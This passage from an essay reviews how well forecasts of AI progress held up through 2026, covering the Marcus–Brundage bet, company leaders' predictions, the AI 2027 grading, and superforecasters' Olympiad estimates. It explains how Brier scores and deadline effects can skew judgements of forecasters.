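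- *Code.* Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, but "not perfectly", and the bet asks for code without bugs.
- *Proofs.* AI wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, which makes the conversion task look achievable, but the judges would need a perfect score on papers from several fields.
- *Discoveries.* The mathematical results of 2026 are the best candidates. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and whether Levent Alpöge's guidance was more than "little" human involvement.
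- *Books and screenplays.* These look furthest away. In August the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence still called the agents' writing poor.

The number of tasks AI completes will be more informative than who wins the bet. Brundage needs AI to succeed at at least eight of the ten tasks, so Marcus would win if it failed only at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. By then AI might be able to do everything on the list that an ordinary adult can do, and much that a lawyer or programmer can. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they didn't say that success at seven would be evidence against it. A defender of AI could reasonably call seven a great advance.

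### Optimistic forecasts that failed or came late

Company leaders have made many predictions with dates, and several of the dates have passed. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against it, and an investor raised the proposed stake to $10 million. Taylor graded Musk's forecast "mostly false" but cautioned that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", would come that year or "next year for sure". It hadn't arrived by early December 2026, when the best models still couldn't do Epoch's office work to the standard its staff have to meet.

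Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At six months, Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines isn't what matters. The forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. McLau was wrong about the year but much closer than anyone who had expected a solution to take decades.

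*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected after ten months would take about fifteen. Averaging all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the group thought less central than what the models could do. It averaged over categories instead, which made its own forecast look worse. The group also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on track, including the one of coding agents that were impressive but unreliable, but admitted that some of these had been easy to get right.

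In November 2026 the same group reached a very different result with another measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimates, which implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. That was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. They had moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they do revise their view in response to evidence. But the new evidence is much weaker than a set of benchmark scores, because it concerns one company and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the total speed-up, from AI and everything else, had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

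### Cautious forecasts that events overtook

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks of the coming century and answered some shorter-term questions about AI. One was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance on average, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though they failed the hardest problem. Planned Obsolescence notes that several systems got full marks a year later.

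People who bet on slow progress did badly too. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would arrive by January 1, 2026. The milestones, listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, include the Olympiad gold medal, a score above 90% on a test of competition mathematics, and a robot that reliably washes dishes. Traders on Manifold later gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. The robot still had not appeared, but two of the other milestones were enough for them to lose.

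AI companies' forecasts can also be too cautious. Taylor recorded a 2025 forecast from OpenAI that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This counts against the view that companies' forecasts are only advertising.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised almost everyone. A week before Alpöge announced it, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many of them don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Claude itself put the probability of a solution within a 40-day period at 0.05%. Within a week, the price of a bet on a real-money market that P versus NP, another famous open problem, would be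 solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction.

A forecast of "2035" is also harder to refute than it looks. If 2035 is the forecaster's median, they think there is a 50% chance of an earlier date, and an early result may be one of the less likely outcomes. To find out how wrong the forecasters were, we need the probability they gave to a proof by the end of 2026.

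### Scoring the whole list

The Brier score is the usual way to grade such probabilities. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

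On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the specialists' 8.6% scores about 0.84. Both scores are terrible, but they cover only one question. Suppose a superforecaster says 2.3% on a hundred different questions and two of the events happen. Ninety-eight forecasts score almost 0 and two score 0.95, so the average is about 0.02, which is excellent. If twenty of the events had happened, the average would be 0.19, worse than the 0.16 from saying 20% every time. A critic could make the forecaster look foolish by printing two misses from either record, and readers who saw only those misses couldn't tell which record they came from.

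The choice of question matters as much. McLau's 60% for a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 scores 0.36, and a sceptic who said 2% scores almost 0. If the deadline had been the end of 2026, the sceptic would probably have scored badly instead.

The same problem affects reviews of the whole field. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but called the collection a "convenience sample" and noted that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports that forecasters overestimated progress that year, but advises them as a group not to change their views much because of it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated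 progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast from March 2025, which many readers accused of repeating company hype, was also too slow.

These findings may all be right, since they cover different periods and different people. But how much "a little" matters depends on who is relying on the forecast. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took between six and 18 months. A government preparing for AI over a decade could ignore a year's delay, but a company that hired or fired people because of the promise waited up to three times as long as it had planned.

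Deadlines also distort the record. A forecast that something will happen by 2025 can fail only at the deadline, while a forecast that it won't happen before 2035 can fail at any time, but nobody can confirm it until 2035. People looking back after a slow year therefore find many failed promises and few cautious forecasts whose dates have passed, even if the cautious forecasters are doing well. After a year like 2026, people notice the cautious forecasts that failed, though many others have not reached their dates.

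The best protection is to settle the list of predictions before the results are known. The *State of AI Report* does this every year, and according to Lee it marked its previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong. A prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them. Grading still leaves room for judgement. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a well-known 2024 essay on the future of AI, acknowledges that one of its marks depends on how broadly one reads a claim about companies keeping their best models secret.

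Planned Obsolescence went further by attaching probabilities. In January 2026 the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those estimates were right, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August it had done roughly four: finishing a *Pokémon* game, solving the Olympiad's hardest problem, probably making a simple video game from a short description, and, at least in spirit, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. The forecaster concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.
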